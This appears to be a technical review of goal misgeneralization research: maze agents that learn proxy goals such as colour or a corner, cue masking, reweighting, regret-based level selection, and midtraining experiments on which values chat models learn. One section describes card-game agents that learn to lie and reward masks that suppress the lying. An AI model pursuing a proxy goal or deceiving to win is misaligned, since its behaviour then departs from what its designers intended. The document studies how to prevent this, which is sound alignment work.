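Suppose an agent trains to reach a yellow line. In some episodes the line is grey, but the reward is the same. The table compares three rules the agent might learn. When there are two objects, the episode ends as soon as the agent reaches either one.

| Rule | Yellow line alone | Grey line alone | Grey line and unrewarded yellow gem | Later test: red line and yellow gem |
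|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to yellow | reward | no reward | no reward | takes the gem |
| Go to the line | reward | reward | reward | takes the line |
| Go to yellow if visible, otherwise the line | reward | reward | no reward | takes the gem |

If the line is grey in 30% of episodes, an agent following "go to yellow" gets the reward in those episodes only by luck. Masking therefore penalizes an agent that relies on colour alone. But it can't distinguish the other two rules, because they produce the same moves whether the line is yellow or grey. An agent could learn to find grey lines perfectly and still take the yellow gem in the conflict test.

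Episodes with an unrewarded yellow gem distinguish between the two goals, provided the line is not yellow. If both objects were yellow, the agent could learn to prefer yellow lines to yellow gems without learning whether shape matters more than colour.

If the line is grey in every training episode, the agent cannot learn to seek yellow. A yellow gem in the test is then new to it, and the training reward doesn't indicate how the agent will respond.

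The learning process may favour one goal even when the reward doesn't distinguish between them. In the simplest version of Brown and Young's model, training on a yellow line gives yellow and the line shape a value of 1 each, so the agent is indifferent between a red line and a yellow gem. If training also includes episodes in which the line has no colour, the shape alone must reach the target value of 2. The shape therefore ends at 2 and yellow at 0, and the agent takes the red line in 88% of the episodes in which it reaches either object. If grey counts as a colour with its own value, the shape ends at 1.33 and yellow at 0.67, and the agent takes the red line in 66% of such episodes.

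Brown and Young did not hide any cues, so these figures extrapolate from their model. They also depend on the model's assumption that training moves the value of every goal object towards the same fixed number. A real agent might continue to value yellow lines more than grey ones without doing any worse in training, and yellow could then still outweigh shape.

The method of hiding colour matters too. A grey line is bright in all three colour channels, so an agent that finds the yellow line through the green channel alone would find a grey one just as easily. Burgert and colleagues converted their test pictures to greyscale, but they also describe *channel shuffling*, which reorders the channels. Shuffling either leaves a yellow line yellow or turns it cyan or magenta. On a black background, magenta is invisible in the green channel and cyan is invisible in the red one, so an agent that relied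 on either channel alone would miss some lines.

### An accidental mask

The original yellow-line maze already hid cues unintentionally. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's sample of levels, shrinking the picture hid the line about 50% of the time and the gem about 20% of the time.

This difference can pass for a preference for colour. Suppose an agent has no preference and heads for whichever object it can see. If it sees both or neither, it is equally likely to reach either one. Its chance of taking the gem is then

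½ + ½ × (0.8 − 0.5) = 65%

where 0.8 and 0.5 are the chances that the gem and the line are visible. The result is the same whether or not the two objects tend to vanish together. Even an agent that always chose the line when it could see it would take the gem in 40% to 50% of episodes. One that always chose the gem when it could see it would do so in 80% to 90%.

Langosco and colleagues measured 89%, so the mask probably doesn't account for the whole preference. Because of the mask, though, 50% is the wrong baseline for an indifferent agent.

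Shrinking also affected training. When the line vanished, its colour and shape disappeared together, which favoured neither. When a few pixels remained, they showed the colour but hardly the shape, so "go to yellow" worked but "go to the line" was hard to follow. This was the reverse of the grey-line example. Shrinking may have added to the original agent's preference for colour, but it can't explain the same preference in the small mazes.

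### Imitators that copy the wrong cue

Deliberate masking has a longer history in *imitation learning*, in which a system learns from recordings of an expert. The simplest method, *behavioural cloning*, trains a network to predict the expert's action from what the expert could see. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates a danger of this method with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict the recorded braking from the light. When the network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the network fails to brake for a pedestrian. A network trained with the dashboard masked has to learn from the view of the road.

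They call this *causal misidentification*, because the network treats an effect of braking as its cause. *CIVIL* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a robot learns to make coffee from demonstrations where the cup is always next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl.

To produce the problem on purpose, de Haan and colleagues displayed the player's previous action as a small number on the screen of three Atari games. In Pong, networks given the number predicted the expert's actions in unseen recordings better than networks without it, but played worse. They also reproduced results from a driving simulator, where a network given the car's past path predicted the recordings better than one without it, but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

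Their remedy is to first compress each game picture into 30 or 50 numbers and train a network with a random selection of these set to zero. The network also receives a mask showing which numbers were zeroed, so it learns a policy for every possible mask. With 30 numbers, there are about a billion masks. They then let the network play with different masks and use the scores to estimate which numbers are worth keeping. In Pong and UpNDown, this raised the score to that of a network that had never seen the previous action. In Pong, the chosen mask kept the ball and paddles and left out the number added to the picture to show the previous action.

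Random masking alone helped much less. When de Haan and colleagues skipped the second step and showed the network the full input, the network did better than ordinary cloning in only one of the three games. We would expect this if the network had learned to use the previous action when it was visible and to rely on other information when it was missing.

The second step works because the agent's own play resolves the ambiguity in the recordings. In the yellow-line maze, a policy that ignored colour and one that ignored shape would score the same in every training level, so scores could not guide the choice of mask. The study measured the agents' scores and checked which inputs the selected policy used, but it did not give the agents a choice between two goals.

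*ChauffeurNet* (2018) describes a driving network trained with the car's past motion hidden in 50% of the examples. The designers hid it because a network that sees past motion can learn to ignore a stop sign unless the car is already slowing down. The network could still learn to continue the past motion when it is visible and look at the road otherwise, so they tested the trained network in 20 simulated scenarios with and without stop signs. It behaved correctly in all of them, which is good evidence that it responded to the signs. It is less clear how much the masking contributed, because every version they compared used it.

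Another solution is to leave the cue out after training too. *Versatile Behavior Diffusion for Generalized Traffic Agent Simulation* (2024) also drops the vehicles' past paths half the time in training, but afterward gives the model only their current positions. Simulated traffic became more accurate on every measure reported. Leaving the cue out prevents the model from using it, but it also means researchers can't learn which cue the model would rely on if it had both.

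### Dropping whole objects

OREO, a method from *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021), hides objects at random, so it can be used when the designer doesn't know which cue is misleading. It first trains a network to compress game images into grids of codes, each drawn from a list of 512. Parts of an image that look alike, such as the two paddles in Pong, tend to get the same or similar codes. While the policy learns to imitate the expert, OREO drops each code with 50% probability, which removes all the areas with that code at once.

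The researchers tested OREO on 27 Atari games, again with the previous action on the screen. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human 100%, OREO averaged 105.6% and ordinary cloning 73.2%. Dropping random blocks of the network's internal picture instead of whole objects gave 91.7%. In Breakout and Asterix, however, OREO scored below ordinary cloning. In a driving task, it raised the success rate on routes with one turn from 43% to 70%.

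These results measure task performance. OREO encourages the policy to use every object, and the OREO paper acknowledges that the method does not identify which objects caused the expert's actions, so it is poorly suited to determining which goal an agent learns. In the yellow-line maze, colour and shape belong to the same object, so masking it would hide both. In CoinRun, the coin and the right-hand end of the level are separate, but hiding the coin would teach the agent to manage without it by running to the right-hand end. Random masking can therefore favour the proxy goal as easily as the intended one.

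In the same study, a Pong policy trained on ordinary pictures relied on the scoreboard to predict the expert's actions, and played poorly with or without it. Another policy, trained with the scoreboard blanked out throughout training, could still play well when the scoreboard was shown again. The scoreboard is an easy case because the designer already knows that a good player doesn't need it.

### Masks from rewards and from instructions

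In *MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2024), the agent learns its own mask. A small network multiplies each pixel by a number between 0 and 1, and the rest of the agent receives the result. This network is trained only on the same error signal as the *critic*, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, so hiding a useful pixel increases the error by making the estimates worse. During training, the researchers also blend unrelated photographs into the pictures. Irrelevant pixels then change without affecting the reward, which favours dimming them.

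The agents trained on simulated control tasks with plain backgrounds, then performed the same tasks with unfamiliar videos in the background. On the harder set of videos, MaDi earned an average reward of 664, compared with 481 for the same method without a learned mask. Without the added photographs, MaDi averaged only 183. It also earned more reward than the alternatives on a task where a real robot arm had to reach a red target on a screen.

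Grooten and colleagues define a distraction as a pixel whose value does not affect the best policy or the expected reward. That definition works for a background video but does not help with tied goals. Either cue is enough to earn full reward, so the reward does not favour masking one over the other. MaDi also dims all three colour channels of a pixel by the same amount, so it can darken a yellow line but cannot remove its colour while keeping its shape.

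*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses language to supply the missing information. A robot has to learn a person's preferences from demonstrations, such as carrying a mug along a path that curves around a laptop. The same path might mean that the person wants the mug kept away from the laptop, kept near the person, or simply moved in a curve. The robot observes the positions and rotations in the scene as 19 numbers. A language model reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks which of the numbers matter.

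Setting the other numbers to zero would make any mistake by the language model costly. Instead, Hwang and colleagues add noise to the supposedly irrelevant numbers and penalize the learned reward r for changing:

penalty = Σ (1 − m_j) |r(s with noise in number j) − r(s)|

The sum runs over all 19 numbers, and m_j is 1 if the language model marked number j as relevant and 0 otherwise. Strong evidence in the demonstrations can still outweigh a wrong mask. On average, a method that used the instruction without a mask needed up to 4.7 times as much data to perform as well.

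When the instruction was vague, such as "Stay away", the language model compared the demonstration with the shortest path and suggested what the person might have meant. Its suggestions included the right meaning 76.4% of the time.

This study comes closer to measuring a goal than the others, because the researchers tested whether the learned reward ranked pairs of paths as the person's true preferences would. Using 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot, they also measured how much the learned reward changed when irrelevant numbers changed, and it changed less with masking. They did not train an agent on tied goals and then give it a conflict test. The masks work because an instruction distinguishes between preferences that fit a demonstration equally well. The equivalent for the yellow-line agent would be telling it that colour doesn't matter.

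Even then, the penalty has to apply in the right situations. The rule "yellow if visible, otherwise the line" affects the agent's choice only when a second object is present. When the line is alone, an agent following the rule goes to it whatever its colour, so changing the colour would not expose the rule.

### Masking the reward instead

A similar name covers a different technique. In Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025), in *Strategy Masking*, the agent's observations stay the same and the mask applies to parts of its reward. The researchers trained agents to play Coup, a card game in which players can claim to hold cards they don't have. They split the reward into four parts, for winning, successfully challenging a lie, lying successfully, and tempting an opponent into a mistaken challenge. The agent learns a separate estimate Q_k of each future reward and picks the action with the highest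 weighted total:

m_win Q_win + m_challenge Q_challenge + m_lie Q_lie + m_bait Q_bait

The weights m form the mask. Suppose a lie has an estimated value of 4.0 for winning and 0.9 for lying, while an honest move has 3.8 and 0.2. With a weight of 1 on winning and 0 on everything else, the agent lies. Changing the weight on lying to −1 gives the lie a total of 3.1 and the honest move 3.6, so the agent chooses the honest move without further training.

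Keane and colleagues did this with an agent trained only on the reward for winning. Negative weights on lying almost eliminated lies and barely changed how often the agent won. With a weight of 1, it lied up to 70% of the time and won less often. These results directly measure the agent's choices, unlike most results on masking observations. Designers must name the behaviour in advance, and the method applies only to agents that choose actions by estimating each action's value.

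Rewarding each goal separately would not distinguish goals that always coincide in training. If a designer gave the yellow-line agent one reward for reaching yellow and another for reaching a line, it would receive both at the same moment in every training episode. The agent would learn its estimates for the two rewards from identical numbers, so nothing in training would tie one estimate to colour and the other to shape. In Coup, by contrast, winning and lying can each happen without the other, so the agent learns the two estimates from different numbers.

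### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have hidden one of two tied cues from an agent during training and then tested which goal it preferred when the cues conflicted. The closest evidence comes from image classifiers. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) repainted a large set of photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. They then tested networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Among answers that matched either cue, a network trained on ordinary photographs followed shape 22% of the time, and one trained on the repainted set did so 81% of the time.

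Burgert and colleagues point out that the texture in those test pictures also fills the background, which biases the test towards texture. But both networks were tested on the same pictures, so this bias is unlikely to explain such a large difference between them. Making a cue useless throughout training can evidently change which cue a classifier follows later.

Accuracy on ordinary photographs also fell from 76.1% to 60.2%, although a network trained on both sets together reached 74.6%. Milder changes to the training images can also shift a network's preference towards shape. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), a network trained with distorted colours, blur, noise and gentler cropping followed shape 55.2% of the time, and 62.2% after longer training. Heavier cropping made networks rely more on texture, probably because it often cuts off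 an object's outline.

A direct test on agents could use Ramanauskas and Şimşek's 5-by-5 mazes with black backgrounds. Researchers would train five groups of 100 agents to reach a line. For one group the line would always be yellow, and for the other four it would instead be cyan or magenta in 10%, 50%, 90% or all of the episodes. At 40 GPU minutes per agent, the 500 training runs would take about 330 GPU hours. If agents' preferences had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, each group's average would have a standard error of about 2 points, small enough to detect a difference of about 6 points between groups.

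Each agent would first have to reach a lone cyan or magenta line, to show that it could find a line without yellow. An agent may lose competence when masking changes between training and testing. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025), a robot policy trained without some of its image features succeeded only 2% of the time when it received all of them.

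The conflict tests would pair a yellow gem with a red line and then with a green one, because red and green lines gave different results before. Each maze would appear twice, with the objects swapped. Another set of agents should train with the shape hidden, using a plain yellow square in place of the line, to check whether masking works equally well for shape and color. If the agents trained with color hidden reached lone cyan and magenta lines easily but still took the yellow gem as often as the unmasked group, they would probably have learned to use shape only when yellow was missing.

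## Changing how often the goals come apart in training

Masking changes what an agent sees in an episode. *Reweighting* leaves the episodes as they are and changes how often each kind occurs, or how much each one counts. Suppose a share α of the training episodes are distinguishing, and an agent that pursues the proxy goal loses an amount Δ of reward in each of them. On average, the proxy then costs the agent

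α × Δ

per training episode. If α is 1% and the designer samples the distinguishing episodes ten times as often relative to the rest, their share rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.99), or about 9%, and the average cost rises about ninefold. If the training data contain no distinguishing episodes, the cost is zero whatever the weights.

The same holds under Friedl and colleagues' stricter definition of ambiguity. An agent that pursues the wrong goal optimally is also optimal on any mixture of the training distributions.

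Changing how often tied episodes are sampled can still affect which goal an agent learns, even though the reward in those episodes favours neither goal. In the original yellow-line maze, for example, sampling the largest mazes more often would show the agent more pictures in which the line is too small to have a visible shape, which might strengthen a preference for colour.

### More episodes or heavier ones

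A designer can give rare episodes more influence by sampling them more often or by multiplying their *loss*, the error that training tries to reduce. On average, both methods change the network in the same direction. *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay* (2020) shows a similar result for *experience replay*, in which an agent learns from stored experience. Sampling some experiences more often has the same expected effect as sampling them all equally with a different loss.

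In practice, the methods differ because networks learn from small random batches. Sampling produces many ordinary updates from the rare episodes, while weighting produces a few very large ones. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, use a model with one parameter, θ, to illustrate the problem. One group of examples pulls θ towards −1 when θ is below zero, and a second group pulls it towards 1 when θ is above zero. The second group makes up only 10% of the data but should make up 60%, so 1 is the better value for θ to settle at.

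With a learning rate of 0.5, sampling works well. The designer draws 60% of the examples from the second group, and each one halves the distance between θ and 1. Weighting gives each of these examples a weight of 6, so each step is three times the distance to 1. If θ starts at 1.1, successive examples from the second group move it to 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and −2.2. Once θ is below zero, only examples from the first group change it, and it settles at −1. A lower learning rate reduces the overshooting, but An and colleagues show that the extra noise from weighting can still leave θ at the worse value.

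In *Upsample or Upweight?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained models on languages with very different amounts of text. They found that sampling the rare languages more often made training converge faster but increased the risk of overfitting, because the same few texts were repeated. This is less of a problem in a maze game, where the designer can generate new distinguishing levels.

Loss weights can also lose their effect as training goes on. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights that favoured one animal by up to 256 to 1. The weights had a large effect early on, but after 1,000 passes through the data most of them made no detectable difference. A network that can classify every training picture correctly doesn't have to trade accuracy on one animal for accuracy on the other. Penalizing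 large network parameters restored some of the effect. It is unclear how far this result applies to maze agents, because an agent that keeps meeting new levels may never fit them all.

### How many moved coins are enough?

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents, varying how often the coin was placed randomly. Doing this in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced how often agents in the test ran to the end of the level without getting the coin, and doing it more often reduced this further. They counted capability failures separately, in the training levels.

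If the 2% applied evenly to Langosco and colleagues' 100,000 levels, about 2,000 had moved coins. A script by Armstrong and colleagues that did little but run right picked up more than half of the randomly placed coins, so probably fewer than half of those 2,000 levels penalized an agent for simply running right. The share of levels that favoured the coin over the end of the level may therefore have been below 1%. Langosco and colleagues did not try any share between zero and 2%, so the smallest effective share is unknown.

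Widening the region where the cheese could appear in the corner maze had a much weaker effect. Agents kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large, even though most training levels already had cheese outside the exact corner when the region was smaller. In a 3-by-3 region, for instance, eight of the nine squares are not the corner.

The likely reason is that α was large but Δ was small. An agent can go to the corner first and then look for cheese nearby. In open ground, this adds at most eight steps when the region is 3 by 3, which reduces the reward by less than 1% with a discount of 0.999 per step. Training on these levels therefore discourages the agent from stopping at the corner, but barely discourages it from starting its search there. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent that runs past a coin halfway along the level usually gets nothing.

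Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran a related test in which only some training levels had cheese outside the corner, always within a limited region. Under ordinary training, the agents did badly on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, whatever the size of that region.

### What a small training error can hide

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two theorems about when training rules out a proxy goal. They assume returns lie between 0 and 1, and that a share α of the training levels are C-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. After training, the agent meets a new mix of levels in which a share β are C-distinguishing.

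Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize the average return over the training levels, but it rarely finds the best policy. The theorems therefore assume that training can output any policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best.

By the first theorem, if α ≤ ε, one of these acceptable policies is optimal for the proxy goal in the new levels and falls more than βC short of the best return for the intended goal. The proof uses a policy that always pursues the proxy optimally. By definition, this policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels, and it loses at most 1 in each of the others. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, within the tolerance. Like Friedl and colleagues' lemma, the theorem shows only that training could produce such a policy.

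The second theorem replaces the average with the worst case. An agent's *regret* in a level is the difference between the best possible return there and its own:

regret = best possible return − agent's return

*Minimax regret* training is meant to find the policy whose largest regret in any level is as small as possible. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the minimum is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, and so in any mix of levels.

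Suppose that in the earlier 5-by-5 grid, 99% of training episodes use the tied level, with the cheese in the top left corner, and 1% use the separated level, with the cheese in the opposite corner. The tolerance is 0.02.

| What the agent does | Average loss in training | Largest regret | Acceptable on average? | Acceptable in the worst case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the cheese | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
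| Goes to the top left corner and stays there | 0.010 | 0.997 | yes | no |
| Goes to the top left corner, then to the cheese | 0.0001 | 0.008 | yes | yes |

Ordinary training can produce the agent that stays in the corner, because that agent loses 0.997 in only one training episode in a hundred. If 90% of later episodes use the separated level, its average loss will be about 0.9. Minimax regret rules this agent out, however rare the separated level is in training.

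The last row shows a limit of the second theorem. The agent still visits the corner unnecessarily, but it then reaches the cheese and loses very little. The theorem guarantees only good returns, so the agent may still pursue the proxy when this barely lowers its return.

Raising the share of separated episodes above the tolerance doesn't make ordinary training safe either. When 3% of episodes are separated, the agent that stays in the corner in all of them loses 0.030 on average and is no longer acceptable, but an agent that stays there in only half of them loses 0.015 and is still acceptable.

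The guarantee also weakens if the agent can't see everything relevant. In the original yellow-line maze, shrinking the picture sometimes erased the line, so no policy could always take the shortest path to it. Some regret is unavoidable in that case, and a policy can minimize its worst-case regret without doing as well as it could in easier levels.

### Choosing levels by their regret

Searching every possible level for the worst case is impractical, so researchers approximate the search with *unsupervised environment design*. A program looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on them. The designer doesn't have to know what the proxy goal is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two such methods with *domain randomization*, the ordinary method of drawing new levels from a fixed mix.

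The simpler method is *robust prioritized level replay*. It alternates at random between looking for useful levels and training on them:

1. In about two thirds of cycles, the program draws new levels from the same mix that domain randomization uses. The agent plays them without learning, and the program estimates its regret in each.
2. The program stores the levels with the highest regret in a buffer that holds 4,096.
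3. In the remaining cycles, it picks levels from the buffer, favouring those with high regret, and the agent trains on them.
4. It then updates their regret estimates. Once the agent does well in a level, its estimated regret falls and another level can replace it.

If 1% of new levels are distinguishing, a batch of 256 contains two or three of them on average. An agent that always goes to the corner has high regret on these levels and little on the rest, so the distinguishing levels accumulate in the buffer and the agent trains on them far more than 1% of the time. Its regret on them falls as it learns to look for the cheese.

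The second method, ACCEL, also edits the levels. After each round of training, it makes 12 small changes to the levels the agent has just played, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square, and stores the new versions if their regret is high. In the main experiments, the edits never moved the cheese relative to the corner or the dish, so ACCEL could create new distinguishing levels only by editing existing ones.

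Both methods require the best possible return in a level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could calculate it exactly in their small mazes. They also tried estimating it as the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level, which is more widely applicable. If a corner-seeking agent once found the cheese for a return of 0.95 and now gets nothing, its estimated regret is 0.95. If it has never found the cheese, its estimated regret is zero, and the program may discard a level that the agent badly needs to train on.

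Calculating regret exactly is infeasible in complex environments because it requires the optimal policy, as *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) explains. One alternative is to favour levels that the agent solves only some of the time. Researchers are also still working on better estimates of regret, as in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026).

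Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a seemingly simpler method, selecting the levels with the lowest return. For most training mixes, about 80% of the levels the program stored in its buffer were unsolvable, meaning the mouse couldn't reach the cheese. The agents didn't learn to do well in either kind of level. Selecting by regret avoids this problem because the best possible return in an unsolvable level is zero, so the regret is also zero.

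### Where regret-based selection worked and where it failed

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and also tested 0% and 100%. They then measured the agents' returns in distinguishing levels.

| Environment | Domain randomization | Regret-based selection |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Needed a share of about 10% | Every version worked at 1%, and some worked below that |
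| Cheese on a Dish | Needed about 1% | Worked at lower shares |
| Keys and Chests | Needed about 10% | Worked at lower shares with exact regret, but ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization |

ACCEL with exact regret was the most reliable combination, largely preventing goal misgeneralization in all three environments at every share above zero. Level replay with estimated regret was generally the least reliable of the regret-based methods, and each method failed below some share.

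Keys and Chests was an exception to that ranking. High returns are hard to achieve by chance in the distinguishing levels, which have only 3 chests, so the best return so far is a poor estimate of the best possible one. ACCEL probably made this problem worse by copying the levels that the faulty estimates favoured.

When 0% of the training levels distinguished between the goals, neither method could help in the main experiments, because there were no such levels to select or copy. A version of ACCEL that could move the cheese anywhere did succeed at 0%. That version can create distinguishing levels, so its success doesn't show that reweighting can work without them.

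An agent with a high average return can also still fail in specific cases. For each training setup in the corner environment, the researchers took one trained agent and moved the cheese through 122 positions in a single maze. Agents generally succeeded in more positions when trained with more advanced methods and with higher shares, but some still failed in certain positions.

Training for longer is a possible alternative to selecting levels. In Cheese on a Dish, agents trained by domain randomization with a share of 0.1% gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps, as the first theorem would suggest if further training reduces ε. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps did not match the results of most regret-based methods after 200 million. Because the agent also plays levels without learning from them, the regret-based runs took about twice as much computing time as ordinary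 runs of the same nominal length, but still much less than the 1.5-billion-step runs.

All of these methods depend on the reward being correct in the rare levels. Suppose a bug in the maze game gave the reward for reaching the corner whenever the cheese was elsewhere. A cheese-seeking agent would have high regret in those levels, so the selection program would choose them often and train the agent to stop seeking cheese. Domain randomization would also include the faulty levels, but only at their original low frequency. This is a serious limitation outside games, because designers are most likely to specify the reward badly for unusual situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

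### Ten sentences in ten thousand

Warstadt and colleagues had already run similar experiments with language models in 2020. They paired each of four grammatical features with each of five superficial ones, such as whether a sentence is in title case, to make 20 ambiguous tasks. In training sets of 10,000 sentences, they included 10, 30 or 100 (0.1%, 0.3% or 1%) that distinguished between the two features.

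Each model received a score from −1, if it consistently followed the superficial rule, to 1, if it consistently followed the grammatical one. Across the 20 tasks, models began to favor the grammatical rule at different shares of training examples where the two rules gave different answers, depending on how much text they had been pretrained on.

| Text seen in pretraining | Share of distinguishing sentences at which grammar began to win |
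|---|---|
| 1 million words | The switch was still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion words | Already partly switched at 0% |

The models' preferences also depended on which features were paired. Without any distinguishing sentences, most models preferred grammar to sentence length but strongly preferred title case to grammar. When the grammatical feature was an irregular past-tense verb and the superficial one was title case, the model pretrained on 30 billion words needed only ten distinguishing sentences to adopt the grammatical rule. The models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. The model pretrained on a million words eventually gave up the title-case rule but never adopted the grammatical one, so evidence against one rule does not always teach a model the other.

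These models are small by current standards, and later studies vary the data in somewhat different ways. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about pictures, and varied the share of training examples with misleading cues from 0% to 100%. As the share of these distinguishing examples rose, the models became more accurate on kinds of misleading cue absent from their training data, but less accurate on ordinary questions.

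*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compared training sets in which 10% or 90% of the examples contained a misleading pattern. On one instruction-following task, models trained on pairs of better and worse answers averaged 40.1% accuracy when 10% of examples had the pattern and 37.1% when 90% did. Models trained to imitate good answers averaged 32.9% at the 90% share, so the training method made a bigger difference than the change in data. On a harder task, most models scored close to zero at either share. Neither study trained models on two rules that fit the training data equally well, so they don't update Warstadt and colleagues' thresholds.

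### Why no percentage carries over

The share of training examples that must distinguish the goals varies widely between experiments. In CoinRun, 2% was more than enough, but domain randomization needed about 10% when the cheese was usually in the corner, and the largest language model in Warstadt's study needed only 0.1% on one task. The number of distinguishing examples needed is no more consistent. If each of the 256 parallel mazes changes every 128 steps, 200 million steps cover about 1.6 million levels, so a 0.1% share is roughly 1,600 distinguishing levels. That was not enough in Cheese on a Dish, but ten sentences, each seen five times, were enough for the language model.

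Part of the reason is probably the kind of feedback. With labelled sentences, the model gets the right answer even when it guesses wrong. A mouse that goes to the dish only gets no reward, and it has to reach the cheese to discover that doing so is rewarded.

The share of distinguishing levels needed also depends on the learner's initial preference. In Cheese on a Dish, adding copies of the dish grid raised this share for domain randomization but had much less effect on the regret-based methods. A threshold measured with one way of drawing the maze may therefore not hold for another, even when the levels and rewards are identical.

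Marty and colleagues' compression formula offers a way to think about how many distinguishing examples a learner needs before it switches from the proxy to the intended rule. Suppose the intended rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the proxy, and correcting the proxy takes 10 bits per distinguishing example. The learner should switch after 100 distinguishing examples, which is 1% of a training set of 10,000 but only 0.01% of a million. On this account, the switch depends on the number of distinguishing examples rather than their percentage, and the number required varies with the learner and the two rules.

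Warstadt and colleagues' results can't test this prediction, because they changed the number of distinguishing sentences but not the size of the training set. A direct test would use the same model and pair of rules to compare 10 distinguishing sentences in 10,000, 10 in 100,000, and 100 in 100,000. If the first two gave similar scores, the number would be the better guide, and if the first and third did, the percentage would be.

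## Language models trained on data that fits two values

Warstadt and colleagues' language models learned one of two rules for sorting sentences. More recent experiments test which of two values a chat model learns. Developers usually teach such a model how to behave by *fine-tuning* it on example conversations, and the same conversations can fit several values. In May 2026, researchers working with Anthropic showed that what a model reads before fine-tuning can influence which of these values it acts on afterward. In July, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a test for already trained models that changes what the model believes about its reward.

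### The cheese experiment

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, began with two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a base model with 8 billion parameters that had learned to predict text but not yet to answer as an assistant. For each copy, they wrote a *Model Spec*, a description of how the model should behave and why. Both specs contained the same preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec explained these preferences as a liking for things that are affordable and easy to get. The other explained them as pro-American values, a liking for things associated with American culture.

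Each copy then had two stages of training. In the first, called *midtraining* because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning, each copy trained on varied synthetic documents about its own spec. In the second, both copies trained on the same chat transcripts, in which an assistant states the cheese preferences. These transcripts fit affordability and pro-American values equally well. They also fit a taste in cheese that reflects no wider value.

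Li and colleagues tested the models on topics unrelated to cheese. Some tests measured how often the models preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and others measured how often they endorsed pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The copy that had read about affordability consistently preferred the cheaper items, and the copy that had read about American values took more pro-American positions. The results were averaged over four training seeds.

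Since the fine-tuning data were identical, the difference between the copies must come from the documents. Brown and Young's maze agents also had an earlier training stage that affected what they learned later, but that stage rewarded them for reaching an object. In this experiment, the documents only explain behaviour that the fine-tuning data later demonstrate.

The tests score each value separately, so they are not quite conflict tests. A model that chose cheap furniture and also praised American culture would score well for both values. A conflict test would make the model choose between them, for example by offering a cheap imported bicycle and an expensive American one.

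### Did the documents explain the cheese or teach the value?

The documents could have worked in two ways. They might have determined which value the model took the cheese preferences to express, so that fine-tuning on those preferences strengthened that value and not the other. Or they might have taught the value directly, in which case the fine-tuning on cheese was irrelevant.

Li and colleagues trained a control model on the documents and then on general instructions unrelated to cheese. It showed the value less often than the model trained on both the documents and the cheese data, so the documents alone don't account for the whole effect.

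That comparison leaves another possibility open. The cheese transcripts might push any model slightly towards cheap things, whatever it had read before, and the two influences might simply add up. Ruling this out takes two more models, one trained only on the cheese and one on neither. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, combine the four scores into one number, the *interaction*:

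interaction = both − cheese only − documents only + neither

Suppose a model's score for affordability runs from 0 to 1.

| Training | The influences add up | The documents change what the cheese teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Cheese only | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Documents only | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0.15 |

In both columns, the model with both kinds of training outperforms the model trained only on the documents. Only the interaction between the two kinds of training distinguishes the columns.

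Baines and colleagues repeated the cheese experiment on six models, following the original as closely as they could without all of its data and scoring code. They found these interactions, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | Affordability | Pro-American values |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 (−0.083 to 0.003) | 0.160 (0.110 to 0.210) |
| Gemma | 0.115 (0.069 to 0.162) | 0.043 (0.004 to 0.081) |
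| OLMo | −0.008 (−0.056 to 0.039) | 0.092 (0.049 to 0.136) |
| Qwen | −0.025 (−0.068 to 0.018) | 0.020 (−0.029 to 0.069) |
| Nemo | 0.199 (0.139 to 0.260) | 0.010 (−0.032 to 0.052) |
| Granite | 0.084 (0.039 to 0.129) | 0.062 (0.019 to 0.106) |

Seven of the twelve intervals lie above zero, though the one for Gemma's interaction on pro-American values barely does. Granite is therefore the only model with a clear interaction for both values. Llama, the family Li and colleagues used, has a clear interaction for pro-American values but not for affordability.

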